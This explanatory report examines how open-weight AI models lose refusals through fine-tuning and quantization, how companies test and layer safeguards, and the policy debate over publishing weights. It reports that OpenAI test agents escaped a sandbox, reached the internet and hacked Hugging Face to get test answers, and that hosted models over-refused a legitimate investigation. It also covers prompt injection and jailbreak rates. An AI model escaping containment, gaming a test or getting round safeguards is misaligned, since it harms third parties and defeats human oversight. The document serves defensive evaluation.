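If someone averages the weights of a model that refuses harmful requests with those of a model that doesn't, the result may refuse only some of them. Quantization probably weakens safeguards because it rounds every weight, which can erase the small changes made by safety training. For example, if safety training moved a weight from 0.41 to 0.44 and the compressed format can store only 0.4 or 0.5, both values become 0.4 and the change is lost. Ordinary knowledge may survive better if it depends on larger differences or on many more weights.

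Quantization, which compresses a model, is so common that the loss of safeguards affects even businesses that have never fine-tuned anything. A safety score for the developer's original model may not apply to the compressed copy on a company's server.

### Can a developer make safeguards permanent?

Developers have not yet built refusals that survive determined retraining. According to the UK AI Security Institute's 2025 overview, *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, retraining on a few dozen examples can undo current methods within minutes.

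*Open Technical Problems*, from March 2026, is slightly more positive about the best methods. Their inventors often report that a model withstood thousands or even tens of thousands of harmful training examples. When other researchers tested such models, the best result was resistance to several hundred training steps (in each step, the model learns from a small batch of examples). Methods that lasted longer tended to make the model lose much of its general knowledge and fluency. Even resistance to thousands of steps might not be much of an obstacle, because that much training may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

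Removing dangerous material from the training data seems to work better than adding defences after training. A study by the UK AI Security Institute, the research group EleutherAI and the University of Oxford found it over ten times more effective against harmful fine-tuning, with little loss of performance.

But only the original developer can do this, and it works only for some risks. *Open Technical Problems* concludes that it can keep a model from learning a whole technical field, such as the biology behind biological weapons, but does little for simpler habits such as refusing. Even a model without that knowledge can answer dangerous questions if somebody gives it a textbook to read. The charity would gain almost nothing, because its chatbot needs the habit of responding well to a suicidal teenager.

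Buyers also get little information about how well a model's safeguards would survive. *Open Technical Problems* identified only one leading open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it with harmful fine-tuning before release.

### Repairing a model

A company whose own fine-tuning has weakened a model's refusals is in a better position than a developer trying to stop criminals from removing them, because the company wants to restore them. Guo and colleagues needed only ten safety examples to reduce unsafe answers to 0% after training on 100 harmless examples, and 50 safety examples after training on 5,000 harmless ones. General ability mostly stayed the same, but in one case the score on a reading test fell by more than ten points.

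Han and Takahashi avoid retraining. They compare how an original model processes harmful and harmless prompts, turn the difference into a small add-on file, and attach that file to models fine-tuned from the same original. This raised the Llama group's safety score by about 8.5 points, more than the average loss, with little effect on general ability or on how often the models refused harmless requests. The Qwen models also became safer, but with a larger rise in needless refusals and a larger drop in general ability. Han and Takahashi do not claim that the add-on would withstand an attacker who knows about it.

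A repaired model may have new faults, such as refusing everything that mentions pills, so the charity would also have to repeat its test for needless refusals.

### Test again after every change

The practical rule is to repeat the safety tests after every change to the weights, whether fine-tuning, merging, quantization, a repair or a new version from the developer. *SafeTune* (2026) examined 16 combinations of model and subject, with subjects including maths, code, medicine and law. Safety losses were common but depended on both the model and the subject, so the paper also recommends measuring the safety of each version that a company deploys.

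Four things would make the charity's tests more useful:

- It should test the file that will run on its server. If it fine-tunes a model and then quantizes it, a test between the two steps misses any damage from the second.
- It should give the old and new versions the same prompts, both harmful ones and harmless ones that look alarming.
- It should use more than one set of tests. *SafeTune* used seven, and they disagreed enough to reverse a conclusion.
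- It should run the tests several times, with the settings its users will get. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), a study by Canada's National Research Council, calls for repeated rounds of fine-tuning as well as testing, which costs more.

Even a small test can catch a large rise in unsafe answers. If the rate rose from 6% to 75%, a test with 50 harmful prompts would produce about 38 unsafe answers instead of three. A rise from 1% to 3% is much harder to detect. Even with 200 prompts, the charity would expect six unsafe answers instead of two, and that difference could be due to chance. NVIDIA's Model Risk Bench, which Infosecurity Magazine describes as a set of tools for finding weaknesses and measuring the effect of fixes, may save companies some of this work.

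### Why controls outside the weights are quicker to change

Suppose the charity learns that people are using a new trick to get overdose dosing advice from its chatbot. To correct the weights, it would have to collect examples, train the model, repeat all its safety tests, sign the new file and install it on every server. If it waited for the original developer to correct them, it would depend on that company's timetable and then have to redo its own fine-tuning. A filter is a separate program, so the charity can add a rule the same day that applies to the next message.

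It should still test the rule first. A hasty ban on the word "overdose" would also block people asking what to do about one.

According to Help Net Security, Microsoft and NVIDIA recommend input filtering, output moderation, access restrictions, rate limiting and human oversight. The UK AI Security Institute says anyone who holds a model can trivially switch off such safeguards, but considers them useful against accidents and unsophisticated misuse. The charity's visitors cannot switch off its filters, but they may find ways around them.

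### Filtering what goes in and what comes out

An input filter checks each message before the model reads it. It can stop plainly harmful requests and known tricks, and it can remove a credit card number a user pasted in by mistake. It may miss a request in a language it handles badly, or one spread over ten innocent-looking messages. For a coding agent, a filter that reads only what engineers type would also miss instructions hidden in a bug report. Each check adds delay and uses computing power.

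Output moderation checks the model's answer before the user sees it. It can catch a harmful answer even if the request looked innocent. But it would probably pass a polite, confident and wrong statement about a safe dose, because nothing in the wording is alarming. It also comes too late if an agent deletes a file before writing its reply. To check a whole answer, the charity has to make users wait for it. If the chatbot displays its reasoning, the filter has to check that too.

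Many filters are AI models. Microsoft has announced plans to offer NVIDIA's Nemotron AI Safety models, which look for harmful content, attempts to get round a model's rules and exposure of sensitive data. Besides knowing what a filter looks for, a buyer needs to know how often it succeeds and how often it blocks something harmless. A single accuracy figure can obscure both rates. For example, if one request in a thousand is harmful, a filter that never blocks anything is right 99.9% of the time.

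The figures should also come from tests on messages like the company's own, because a filter that does well on English questions about weapons may do badly on Polish questions about pills.

A second filter helps most when it doesn't make the same mistakes as the first. Suppose an input filter misses 10% of harmful requests, and an output filter misses the answers to 10% of them. If their errors are independent, only 10% of 10%, or 1%, get past both. If both miss the same requests, the second filter adds nothing and 10% get through. The combined miss rate for real filters is probably somewhere in between, and may be closer to 10% for two filters trained on the same examples. The charity can measure this rate by sending a few hundred harmful requests through both filters and counting how many get past both.

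A second invented example illustrates false alarms. Suppose a service receives 100,000 legitimate requests a day and its filter wrongly blocks 1% of them, or 1,000. If the service also receives 100 harmful requests and the filter blocks 90, about 92% of the blocked requests are legitimate. Adding a second filter with the same false-alarm rate would raise the number of wrongly blocked requests to 1,990 if the two filters' errors were independent. Independent errors therefore help two filters catch more harmful requests, but also cause them to block more legitimate ones.

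False alarms can be serious. CBS News reported that the guardrails on Claude Opus and Fable blocked part of Hugging Face's investigation into a break-in.

### Restricting access

Access restrictions limit who can use a model and what the model can reach. Mike Yeh, a vice-president at Microsoft, told Business Standard that the default should be "the least amount of privileges for the agent to do its task" (Aryan, 2026, *AI agents must be given limited access to network*). These limits protect a company from a model that has lost its refusals or been backdoored, even if nobody recognises an attack.

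However, restrictions do not stop an authorised user from misusing the access they have, or a public chatbot from giving bad advice. Restrictions also make an agent less useful. An engineer whose coding agent has to ask permission for every download may give it broader rights to get the work done.

The weights need protection too, because someone who can edit them on the server can undo the safety training or plant a backdoor. RAND recommends isolating weight storage from outside access and regularly scanning the systems that manage the weights for vulnerabilities.

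### Limiting the rate of requests

Rate limiting caps how many requests a user can make in a given time. It works against people who keep trying until something gets through. If each attempt to trick the charity's chatbot had a 2% chance of success, and the attempts were independent, someone with ten attempts would have about an 18% chance of succeeding at least once, and someone with 100 attempts would have about an 87% chance. Rate limiting also slows attempts to copy a model by collecting its answers, and keeps one user from taking up the whole server.

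Rate limits don't stop a harmful request that works the first time, and an attacker can avoid them by using several accounts. The charity's site doesn't require an account, so it would have to count requests by internet address, which everybody in a school or hospital might share. A person in crisis may also send many short messages in a few minutes. Cutting them off would do harm, so the charity might exempt conversations that its crisis detector has flagged.

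### Adding human oversight

Human reviewers can catch problems that filters miss, such as an answer that is harmless in general but wrong for a particular patient. Cooley advises companies that host their own models to combine human review with documentation and technical checks.

Human review is slow and expensive, however. In the example with 100,000 legitimate requests, the filter blocked 1,090 messages a day. At two minutes each, reviewing them would take about 36 hours, or a full day's work for four or five people. A company could review only a sample, but the parent of a poisoned toddler cannot wait for a reviewer. Reviewers may also start approving everything when almost every alarm is false. They would also read about strangers' pregnancies and HIV tests, which the charity may have promised to keep private.

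Reviewers are more useful where there are few decisions and each one matters a lot, as with a coding agent's riskiest commands.

### Who would tell the charity about a new problem?

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and the new version turned out to flatter users excessively and encourage self-harm. OpenAI restored an earlier version without customers having to install anything. *Open Technical Problems* contrasts this with the open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which had more than three million downloads a month. OpenAI could not have undone that release in the same way.

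If Z.ai discovered a dangerous fault in GLM-5.3, it could post a warning, withdraw the file and publish a safer version. The UK AI Security Institute believes that stopping downloads can slow the spread of a harmful model, even though existing copies keep working. But probably nobody would contact the charity, because a developer usually has no list of the companies that run its model. A hosting service might warn its customers, and a charity that rents its model from one should ask for this in the contract.

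A charity that downloaded the file has to look for news itself. Microsoft and NVIDIA recommend watching four things:

- New variants of the model. The developer may have fixed a fault in a later version, or somebody may have published an altered copy under a similar name.
- Changes to the sites that distribute it. If the developer replaces or removes a file without an announcement, that may be the first sign of trouble.
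- New misuse techniques. Microsoft, for example, has published research on its security blog about poisoned datasets and model files that make coding agents run an attacker's code.
- Newly reported vulnerabilities, which can be in the model or in the software that runs it.

Attackers also read announcements of new risks, so Microsoft and NVIDIA urge companies to assess and reduce those risks promptly. One employee should be responsible for this work and have a deputy. It goes much faster if a charity already has a record of its model's hash and ancestry, and of the software that loads the model.

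### What a company can see inside its own model

Records have limits too. Suppose the software company's agent deletes a folder of backups during a routine job. The records show the request, the files the agent read and the command it ran, but not why it chose that command. The company can ask the agent for a reason, but the answer may be false.

On 17 November 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced an AI Transparency Initiative to address this problem. The company says existing controls can monitor much of the activity around AI models but cannot monitor what happens inside them or independently verify the models' accounts of their own behaviour. The initiative covers both closed and open-weight models. Microsoft will take a larger role in a NIST programme that sets standards for AI agents, and will develop open standards with more than 40 organisations, including Adobe, KPMG, Mastercard and Volvo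 Cars. It will also build the results into its own products, including Foundry and Copilot, so that customers can use the evidence in their security and compliance tools.

This is mostly a plan, and Microsoft sells the products that would carry it out. The problem is still real, and self-hosting solves only part of it. A company that holds the weights can record a model's internal activity, but it would need rare expertise to interpret it. In the meantime, the company should use its own software to record every command the agent runs and every file it reads or changes, and store those records where the agent cannot edit them.

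## How do models score on tests built around these risks?

Two tools based on the Microsoft and NVIDIA paper's list of risks came out on 1 December 2026, about six weeks after the paper. NVIDIA released Model Risk Bench, which companies can use to test and improve their own models. Artificial Analysis launched its Safety Index, which ranks models from many developers. NVIDIA describes the index as a separate project that follows the same list of risks.

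### Model Risk Bench

Model Risk Bench is a free set of tools on GitHub that combines risk definitions, evaluations and post-training. The definitions come from the taxonomy. The evaluations cover all five of its categories, but NVIDIA says they address "select" safety questions, so there may not be a test for each of the 30 risks. Post-training, which includes fine-tuning, targets the weaknesses found in the evaluations.

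Suppose the software company's coding agent obeys hidden instructions in 30 of 100 test bug reports. The company could train the model on examples of these attacks and repeat the test. It would also have to check that the agent still fixes bugs as well as before, because an agent that ignored every bug report would pass the security test.

NVIDIA built the tools with Microsoft and members of the Open Secure AI Alliance. Infosecurity Magazine names Cisco, Hugging Face, Reflection, Scale AI, Inflection AI and Hirundo among the contributors. According to IT之家, Cisco supplied models and tools for code security, tool calls, personal information, content safety and tracing a model's origin. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models, is developing a monitor with NVIDIA that checks a model's internal activity for signs of harmful intent. This could allow the software company to respond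 more precisely than with a refusal, for example by blocking one suspicious command and letting the agent finish the rest of its job.

Some of the companies involved had already published before-and-after results from their own projects:

- In March 2026 Hirundo, which edits weights to remove unwanted behaviour, reported 90.8% fewer successful prompt injections against Google's Gemma 3 12B and 60% fewer against OpenAI's gpt-oss. It also reported 53% less bias in Llama 3.1 8B. General ability stayed about the same.
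- In October 2026 Alice, which sells data for safety training, reported that AI21 had used its training environments to make NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 41 points more resistant to prompt injection.
- Alice also worked with Inflection AI, which fine-tuned another Nemotron model to be less sycophantic and less likely to encourage unhealthy attachment. Inflection's alignment score rose by 30%, and the model needlessly refused 1.6% of requests.

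These figures suggest that a company can make an open-weight model considerably safer, but they are hard to compare because some are relative reductions and others are in percentage points. If attacks succeeded 60% of the time, a 90.8% reduction would lower that rate to about 5.5%, while a 41-point reduction would lower it to 19%. The results also come from companies that sell the treatment. Alice built its environments both to train and to test the model, so part of the gain may come from the model learning to recognise Alice's style of attack. A buyer should repeat the test with attacks from another source.

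### What the Safety Index tests

The Safety Index measures how reliably a model refuses harmful requests while still answering harmless ones on the same subjects. Artificial Analysis combines five evaluations in the index. Four are its versions of public tests: FORTRESS-AA, CyberSecEval-AA, Iris Safety-AA and OR-Bench-AA. The fifth is its own test, AA-Safety-Adversarial, which checks whether refusals hold when a user tries common ways of getting around them.

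Knight, Deshpande and colleagues (2025), in *FORTRESS*, published 500 prompts in which experts try to get a model to help with something dangerous. The prompts cover weapons of mass destruction and explosives, political violence and terrorism, and criminal and financial schemes. Each has its own list of four to seven questions for grading the answer. According to Scale AI's leaderboard for the test, *Fortress*, every harmful prompt has a harmless counterpart, and a panel of AI models grades the answers. Scale AI also keeps some prompts private, because developers could train their models on the public ones.

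Small differences between models mean little on a test of 500 harmful prompts. If a model refuses 90% of them, chance alone could move its score by about 2.6 points in either direction, so a 91% score for one model and 89% for another is little evidence that the first is safer.

The index covers only four of the 15 risk types that Artificial Analysis names: offensive cyber, self-harm, child safety and CBRNE weapons. Artificial Analysis started with harms that almost everybody condemns and that have "no legitimate use". It plans to add the others later, including malicious tool calls, non-consensual sexual imagery and all the named risks in data protection, human-AI interaction and bias. Offensive cyber doesn't fit the "no legitimate use" description well, because security teams attack their own systems to find weaknesses. A model that refused all such work could get a high refusal rate but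 be useless to those teams.

The software company would therefore learn little from the index about malicious tool calls, its greatest worry. The health charity would learn something about self-harm but nothing about sycophancy. Both could use the index to rule out models that do badly, but would then have to run their own tests on the rest.

### How the score works

If the index counted only refusals, a model that refused everything would come first. Artificial Analysis therefore takes a "refusal-weighted mean" of two rates: the share of harmful requests a model refuses and the share of harmless requests it answers. Refusals count for more because the harms are so serious. Written as an ordinary weighted average, the score is:

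Score = *w* × refusal rate + (1 − *w*) × compliance rate

Here *w* is the weight on refusals and is more than 0.5. The table uses an invented weight of 0.7 and three invented models.

| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 100% | 0% | 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 0 | 70 |
| Refuses nothing | 0% | 100% | 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 100 | 30 |
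| Separates the two well | 95% | 90% | 0.7 × 95 + 0.3 × 90 | 93.5 |

With these weights, a model that never answers anything still scores 70, which a buyer could mistake for a decent result. A harmonic mean, an average that is zero when either rate is zero, would give both extreme models 0 and the good one about 93.4. The choice of average mainly affects models that do well on one rate and badly on the other.

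The weight can also change the ranking. Suppose a cautious model refuses 99% of harmful requests and answers 60% of harmless ones, while a more helpful model refuses 80% and answers 95%. If refusing harmful requests has a weight of 0.7, the cautious model scores higher, at 87.3 to 84.5, but with equal weights it scores lower, at 79.5 to 87.5.

The charity should therefore look at both rates, not just the score. The harmless requests in these tests are on dangerous subjects, so a model that refuses 40% of them would probably still answer nearly all ordinary questions. But many of the charity's questions sound alarming, so it might prefer the more helpful model, while a school that wanted a homework assistant might prefer the cautious one.

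### Open and closed models face different conditions

Artificial Analysis tests closed-weight models through their developers' own services, including any filters the developers run there. It tests open-weight models on local computers, without separate filters. It aims to simulate what a motivated person could get from each model.

The difference in treatment makes sense for that purpose, because somebody who wants help with a weapon can download GLM-5.3 and run it without a filter but cannot switch off Claude's filters. Testing the open-weight model with a filter would include a safeguard that this person can easily avoid.

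The index may even overstate the safety of open-weight models, because it tests the weights as their developer published them. A determined person can also retrain the weights, and Guo and colleagues found that 100 harmless examples were enough to make a small Llama model answer most harmful requests. A high score shows that a model is good at refusing harmful requests before anyone tampers with it, but is little evidence of how it would behave after an hour of retraining.

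A company that wants to know whether its customer-service assistant will be safe has to consider the whole system, including filters its customers cannot remove. Suppose an open-weight model refuses 85% of harmful requests and answers 95% of harmless ones, and so scores 88 with the invented weights. The company adds a filter that catches 90% of the harmful requests the model would have answered, but also blocks 2% of the harmless ones it would have answered. The whole system then stops 98.5% of harmful requests, answers 93.1% of harmless ones and scores about 97. A real filter might do worse, but the model's published score would still leave out the filter's effect.

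Scores for closed-weight models have a similar limitation. A company that uses an OpenAI model through Microsoft gets Microsoft's filters, so results from testing OpenAI's own service may not match what that company's users experience.

The cloud company Ubicloud treats provider filters differently in its own comparison of models. If a provider blocks a prompt before it reaches the model, Ubicloud leaves that prompt out of the model's score and reports it separately. In an invented example, a closed model's provider filters out 600 of 1,000 harmful requests, and the model refuses 300 of the other 400. An open-weight model without a filter refuses 800 of the same requests, or 80%. The closed model's refusal rate is 75% if the blocked requests are left out and 90% if they count as refusals.

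| Method | Closed-weight model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Count everything that was stopped | 900 of 1,000, or 90% | 800 of 1,000, or 80% |
| Leave out what the filter blocked | 300 of 400, or 75% | 800 of 1,000, or 80% |

The closed-weight service is safer to offer to the public as it stands, but the open-weight model might be better to build on. Ubicloud's method can also be unfair to the closed model, because a filter probably catches the most obvious requests and leaves the model with the difficult ones. Ubicloud found that open models matched its frontier baseline on established benchmarks. Those benchmarks are public, so developers of both kinds of model could have trained for them.

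A full comparison would test every model both with and without filters. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, from the AI safety research group FAR.AI, argues for testing both ways. Testing a model without its protections shows how much harm it could do if they failed, and testing it with them shows whether they work. Outsiders usually cannot test a closed model without its provider's filters, so its developer would have to publish the results without filters.

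For a company that plans to self-host, the fairest use of the Safety Index is to compare open-weight models with each other, because the conditions are the same for all of them. Artificial Analysis provides a separate chart for this. According to iAfrica, Zico Kolter of Gray Swan similarly says that companies hosting a model themselves want to know that "by default, it has reasonable alignment built in".

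### How current models compare

The Safety Index launched with a leaderboard, which Artificial Analysis updates as new models come out. Gray Swan's tracker, which launched the same day, covers prompt injection, a risk the index does not yet test. Gray Swan built 12 of the tracker's 17 benchmarks with NVIDIA, and those 12 cover the taxonomy's five categories (Gray Swan, 2026). Gray Swan pays for its public evaluations itself and controls what it publishes.

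Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro did better on prompt injection than NVIDIA's Nemotron but far worse than Google's two closed models. The figures for Kimi come from Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*.

| Model | Weights | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Google Gemini 4 Argon | Closed | 2.3% |
| Google Gemini 4 Carbon | Closed | 2.5% |
| Moonshot Kimi K3.1 Pro | Open | 64.7% |
| NVIDIA Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Open | 94.3% |

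These are success rates within 15 attempts. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the rate per attempt would be about 0.2% for Gemini 4 Argon, 7% for Kimi and 17% for Nemotron. A stranger who filed ten malicious bug reports would have about a 1.5% chance of taking over a coding agent running on Gemini and about a 50% chance with one running on Kimi. Real attackers learn from their failures, so the attempts are not independent.

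The software company should not rely on either Kimi or Nemotron to recognise an attack. AI21's version of Nemotron might do better than NVIDIA's original, but even if its 41-point gain carried over to Gray Swan's test, which is far from certain, more than half of the attacks would still succeed.

### Two earlier comparisons

Cisco's November 2025 study *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues) tested eight open-weight models. Attacks with a single message succeeded 13.1% of the time on average, and attacks spread over a conversation succeeded 64.2% of the time. Success rates for the conversation attacks ranged from 25.9% against Google's Gemma 3 1B to 92.8% against Mistral Large 2.

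In single-message tests, attacks succeeded slightly less often against Alibaba's Qwen3-32B (12.7%) than against Gemma (15.3%). Over a conversation, though, they succeeded against Qwen 86.2% of the time, more than three times as often as against Gemma. A charity whose users write dozens of messages would have picked the wrong model if it had relied on the single-message results. Gemma's advantage may not be entirely due to safety training, because it is a very small model and may sometimes lack the ability to carry out a harmful request well.

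Cisco's *proprietary problems*, a later report on 15 models, suggests that companies manually review any model whose attack success rates differ by more than 15 percentage points between test conditions. Applying that rule to the gap between single messages and conversations in the 2025 study would mean reviewing seven of the eight models, all except Gemma, which had a gap of 10.5 points.

Cisco's 2025 study did not test closed-weight models, so it cannot show that open-weight models are worse. Chang and colleagues used an AI model to judge whether each attack had worked, and they warn that some of its judgments may be wrong. At least five of the eight models tested (Qwen3-32B, DeepSeek v3.1, GLM-4.5-Air, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Large 2) have successors, so their scores are a poor guide to the current versions.

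FAR.AI's July 2026 leaderboard compared four leading closed-weight models on "universal jailbreaks", which are attacks that work on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject such as biological weapons. It lists 448 for xAI's Grok 4.5 and 249 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Finding one cost about $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini, while searches costing more than $14,200 found none for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

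FAR.AI tested the protections around these models as well as the models themselves. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* counts refusal training, filters on requests and answers, and monitors that read a model's reasoning as safeguards. The models that held up had several independent layers of protection. This supports Microsoft and NVIDIA's advice to use more than one layer. It also means that even if a company had Claude's or GPT's weights, it could not get the same protection from the weights alone.

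A company that chose Grok 4.5 because its weights were private would have got much weaker safeguards against these attacks than one that chose Claude Fable 5. FAR.AI did not test open-weight models, so its results do not show whether Grok's safeguards were better or worse than those of a typical open-weight model. The results also do not prove that Claude or GPT was secure, because FAR.AI used only some publicly known attacks and left out more complex ones.

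Newer versions have since replaced all four models, so the ranking may have changed. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did badly on FAR.AI's test in July, while Gemini 4 Argon had the best result on Gray Swan's prompt injection test in December. The tests measure different things, so the second result does not prove that Google fixed the earlier weakness. A company considering Gemini 4 would need a new test of its resistance to jailbreaks.

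## Do the paper's recommendations answer the objections to open-weight models?

Microsoft and NVIDIA's advice can make an open-weight model much safer for the company that runs it, but it does nothing about a criminal who downloads the same file. If the health charity filters its chatbot's answers and limits how often people can write to it, visitors will find it hard to get advice on poisoning someone. But a poisoner can still run the same model at home without the filters, even if every company follows the advice.

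A company's controls protect some outsiders by making it harder for a model to leak customers' data, for strangers to misuse a public chatbot, and for intruders to take over a badly guarded server and launch attacks from it. But the controls only work on systems the company controls, so they cannot stop criminals who run models on their own computers. That is hardly a fault in a paper written for companies that use models, but the paper's recommendations don't show that publishing a very powerful model is safe.

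### The case against publishing powerful models

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set out the main objection in a statement that Anthropic published on 27 July 2026. He worries that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks. Open-weight models may carry a higher risk of this than closed ones, because it is very hard to apply guardrails to open-weight models or monitor their use, and nobody can withdraw the weights after release.

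When Anthropic discovered that people had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, it banned and reported the accounts and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards, according to CBS News. If they had used a downloaded open-weight model, its developer would probably never have found out and would have had no accounts to ban.

Misusing an open-weight model does not always take much skill. Tse and colleagues point out that ordinary users can download versions that a professional team has already stripped of safeguards. Hugging Face lists thousands of models under the search term "abliterated". Many of these may be small or harmless, but they are easy to find.

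Bans don't always keep people from using closed models. In June 2026 Anthropic told a US Senate committee that operators linked to Alibaba had used about 25,000 fraudulent accounts to hold 28.8 million exchanges with Claude in six weeks, Shivam reported. Alibaba denied it. If the figures are right, each account averaged about 27 exchanges a day, which would look much like ordinary use. Still, Anthropic could count the exchanges and close the accounts.

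Guillaume Princen's remark that open-weight models carry "more risk by definition" goes further than Amodei's argument. Princen made it in a Bloomberg television interview two days before Microsoft and NVIDIA published their paper, and also said "I can't talk for open models" (Bergen and Mackenzie, *Open-source AI models carry more cybersecurity risks*). The remark is roughly true if it compares two releases of the same model, one open and one closed, because publishing the weights removes ways to stop misuse. But not every open model is riskier than every closed one. A small open-weight model that sorts emails is much less useful to a hacker than a closed model that can break into a company.

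Amodei seems to accept this, and calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". The objection is therefore strongest against the most capable models, but it could soon apply to more open-weight models. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open-weight models trail the best closed models by six months to a year. If that gap holds, people will be able to download models as capable as today's best closed models by the end of 2027.

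### What supporters of open weights reply

On 24 July 2026, NVIDIA, Microsoft, Meta and dozens of other companies published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), urging US policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. A week earlier, Moonshot had unveiled Kimi K3, and officials in Washington had raised the possibility of a crackdown on Chinese AI, according to Shepard (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi*.

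The signatories accept the critics' main point, writing that developers cannot control weights after publishing them and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". They argue that prohibition is still the wrong response, partly because attackers already use advanced AI and defenders need models of similar ability to detect and simulate attacks.

It is not clear that defenders would gain more than attackers. Amodei thinks attackers are at least as likely to gain more. Zhang notes that an attacker needs only one way in, while a defender has to guard all of them. Zhang also cites early polling in which experts leaned towards the view that attackers would have the advantage in the short term. The answer may also depend on the type of threat. A software company can sometimes fix a flaw within days of learning about it. Amodei fears that a capable model could help someone quickly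 turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence would take years even if the work went as well as the US programme to speed up COVID-19 vaccines. The signatories' argument is therefore more convincing for hacking than for biology.

They also argue that open weights let many more people find and fix flaws. Mazin Gilbert, who runs the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation, made the same point in reply to Princen, according to Cybernews. There is good evidence that open weights help people find flaws. Researchers could study how fine-tuning damages refusals, or build a scanner for backdoors, because they had the models' weights. The claim about fixing flaws is weaker, since attackers can study the same flaws, and a corrected version helps only those who install it. Tse and colleagues, who favour openness in many cases, warn that the benefit depends on people having the skills and coordination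 to act on what they find.

The signatories' third argument is that closed systems fail too, and that relying on a few of them is dangerous. Shivam gives the example of a state-linked spying campaign in which attackers used Anthropic's Claude Code to find weaknesses and steal data. The export order of June 2026 applied to foreign nationals, but Anthropic withdrew Fable and Mythos from everybody because complying was so complex, according to the Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power*. These are good answers to anyone who thinks keeping weights private is enough, but weak answers to Amodei, who also wants safety tests for closed models.

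Three days after the letter, NVIDIA launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, whose members share tools for finding software flaws and controlling AI agents. Google and OpenAI signed the letter but did not join the alliance, while Anthropic did neither. Infosecurity Magazine reported that the Linux Foundation has overseen the alliance since September.

In the alliance's founding statement, NVIDIA accepts that people can misuse open models but says the risks "are not unique to open systems". It wants to combine openness with strong safeguards, clear rules against malicious misuse, rigorous evaluation and rapid fixes. The alliance's tools should help companies like the one with the coding agent, for example by verifying an agent's identity or isolating it from other systems. They could also help people defend themselves against attackers who use open models. But rules against misuse are hard to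 enforce against an anonymous person who has downloaded a model.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

NVIDIA's main example of why defenders need open models is an attack by closed models. In July 2026, OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to test how well several of its models could hack. It kept them in a sandbox without direct internet access and left out the filters that normally block dangerous hacking, to measure the most they could do.

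The agents found a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, a program that fetched software packages for them, and used it to reach the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face might have the answers to the test, and broke into its servers with stolen credentials and more previously unknown flaws, as OpenAI (2026) admitted on 21 July. The attack ran from 9 to 13 July, according to Forlini (2026).

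Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing whose model was responsible. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and the company connected it to the break-in the next day. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI attributes the attack mainly to a research model it never meant to release.

To investigate, Hugging Face had to submit large numbers of real attack commands to an AI model. Anthropic's Opus and Fable refused much of this work, so Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company estimates that AI analysis took hours instead of the usual days. The attacker's data and the passwords in it never left Hugging Face's systems.

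The case is strong evidence that keeping weights private does not make a model safe. It also supports the signatories' warning that closed systems can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using an improvised message board. The leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand what these findings meant, and the public learned of them only after the attack.

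But the case provides little evidence about the safeguards on the closed models that customers use, because OpenAI had deliberately left those off. OpenAI also deactivated and encrypted the research model and restricted access to it, which no developer can do with published weights. If that model had been on a download site, anybody with enough GPUs could have kept using it.

The refusals support the narrower conclusion that a company should have a capable model of its own ready before it has to investigate an attack. Hugging Face recommends this, but says its experience is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Providers can also give trusted defenders less restricted access. OpenAI gave Hugging Face such access, but only after the attack, and a company that relies on this access still has to send the attacker's data to OpenAI.

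GLM-5.2 was useful because it processed material that the hosted models blocked, and it would presumably do the same for an intruder. One break-in is not enough evidence to tell whether defenders or intruders gain more. OpenAI expects other models, including open-source ones, to match its agents' abilities soon, so developers of open-weight models may have to decide whether to publish models with those abilities.

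### What developers can do before release

Nobody can recall a published model, so the most important decision comes before publication, and only the developer can make it. Tse and colleagues want developers to judge an open-weight model by the worst that someone could turn it into, rather than by how it behaves at release.

To estimate how much danger a release would add, a developer would train a copy of its model on harmful examples or edit the copy's weights, then measure how much the altered copy helps with, for instance, a cyberattack. The developer would also compare the result with what people can already get elsewhere, because a new model adds less danger if an equally capable one is already available to download.

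Zhang describes one such test, from August 2025, of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. On practical biology questions, the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, but other leading open-weight models did about as well. The researchers still concluded that the release could add new biological risks.

Comparisons with existing models can also make a dangerous trend look harmless. Tse and colleagues warn that small increases in risk can add up over many releases. If each of ten releases made attackers 5% more effective than the one before, attackers would end up about 63% more effective, even though every developer could truthfully say that its model had made little difference.

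Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones, according to the risk that remains after the developer has done what it can:

| Zone | Remaining risk | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even if someone alters the model | Publishes the weights |
| Yellow | Tolerable only with further safeguards | Releases the model in stages, or restricts it to vetted researchers, approved users or an online service |
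| Red | Unacceptable | Suspends the release |

One argument for stricter limits on open-weight models than on closed ones is that a developer cannot add account checks or filters to weights that other people have already downloaded.

Z.ai, which helped write the framework, used a tiered release for GLM-5.3 in August 2026. It first gave the model to vetted security partners in controlled settings, then offered it more widely as an online service, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. A tiered release gives partners time to find flaws and defenders time to prepare. Z.ai could have stopped at any point before publishing the weights, but afterward it had no more control than if it had published them on the first day.

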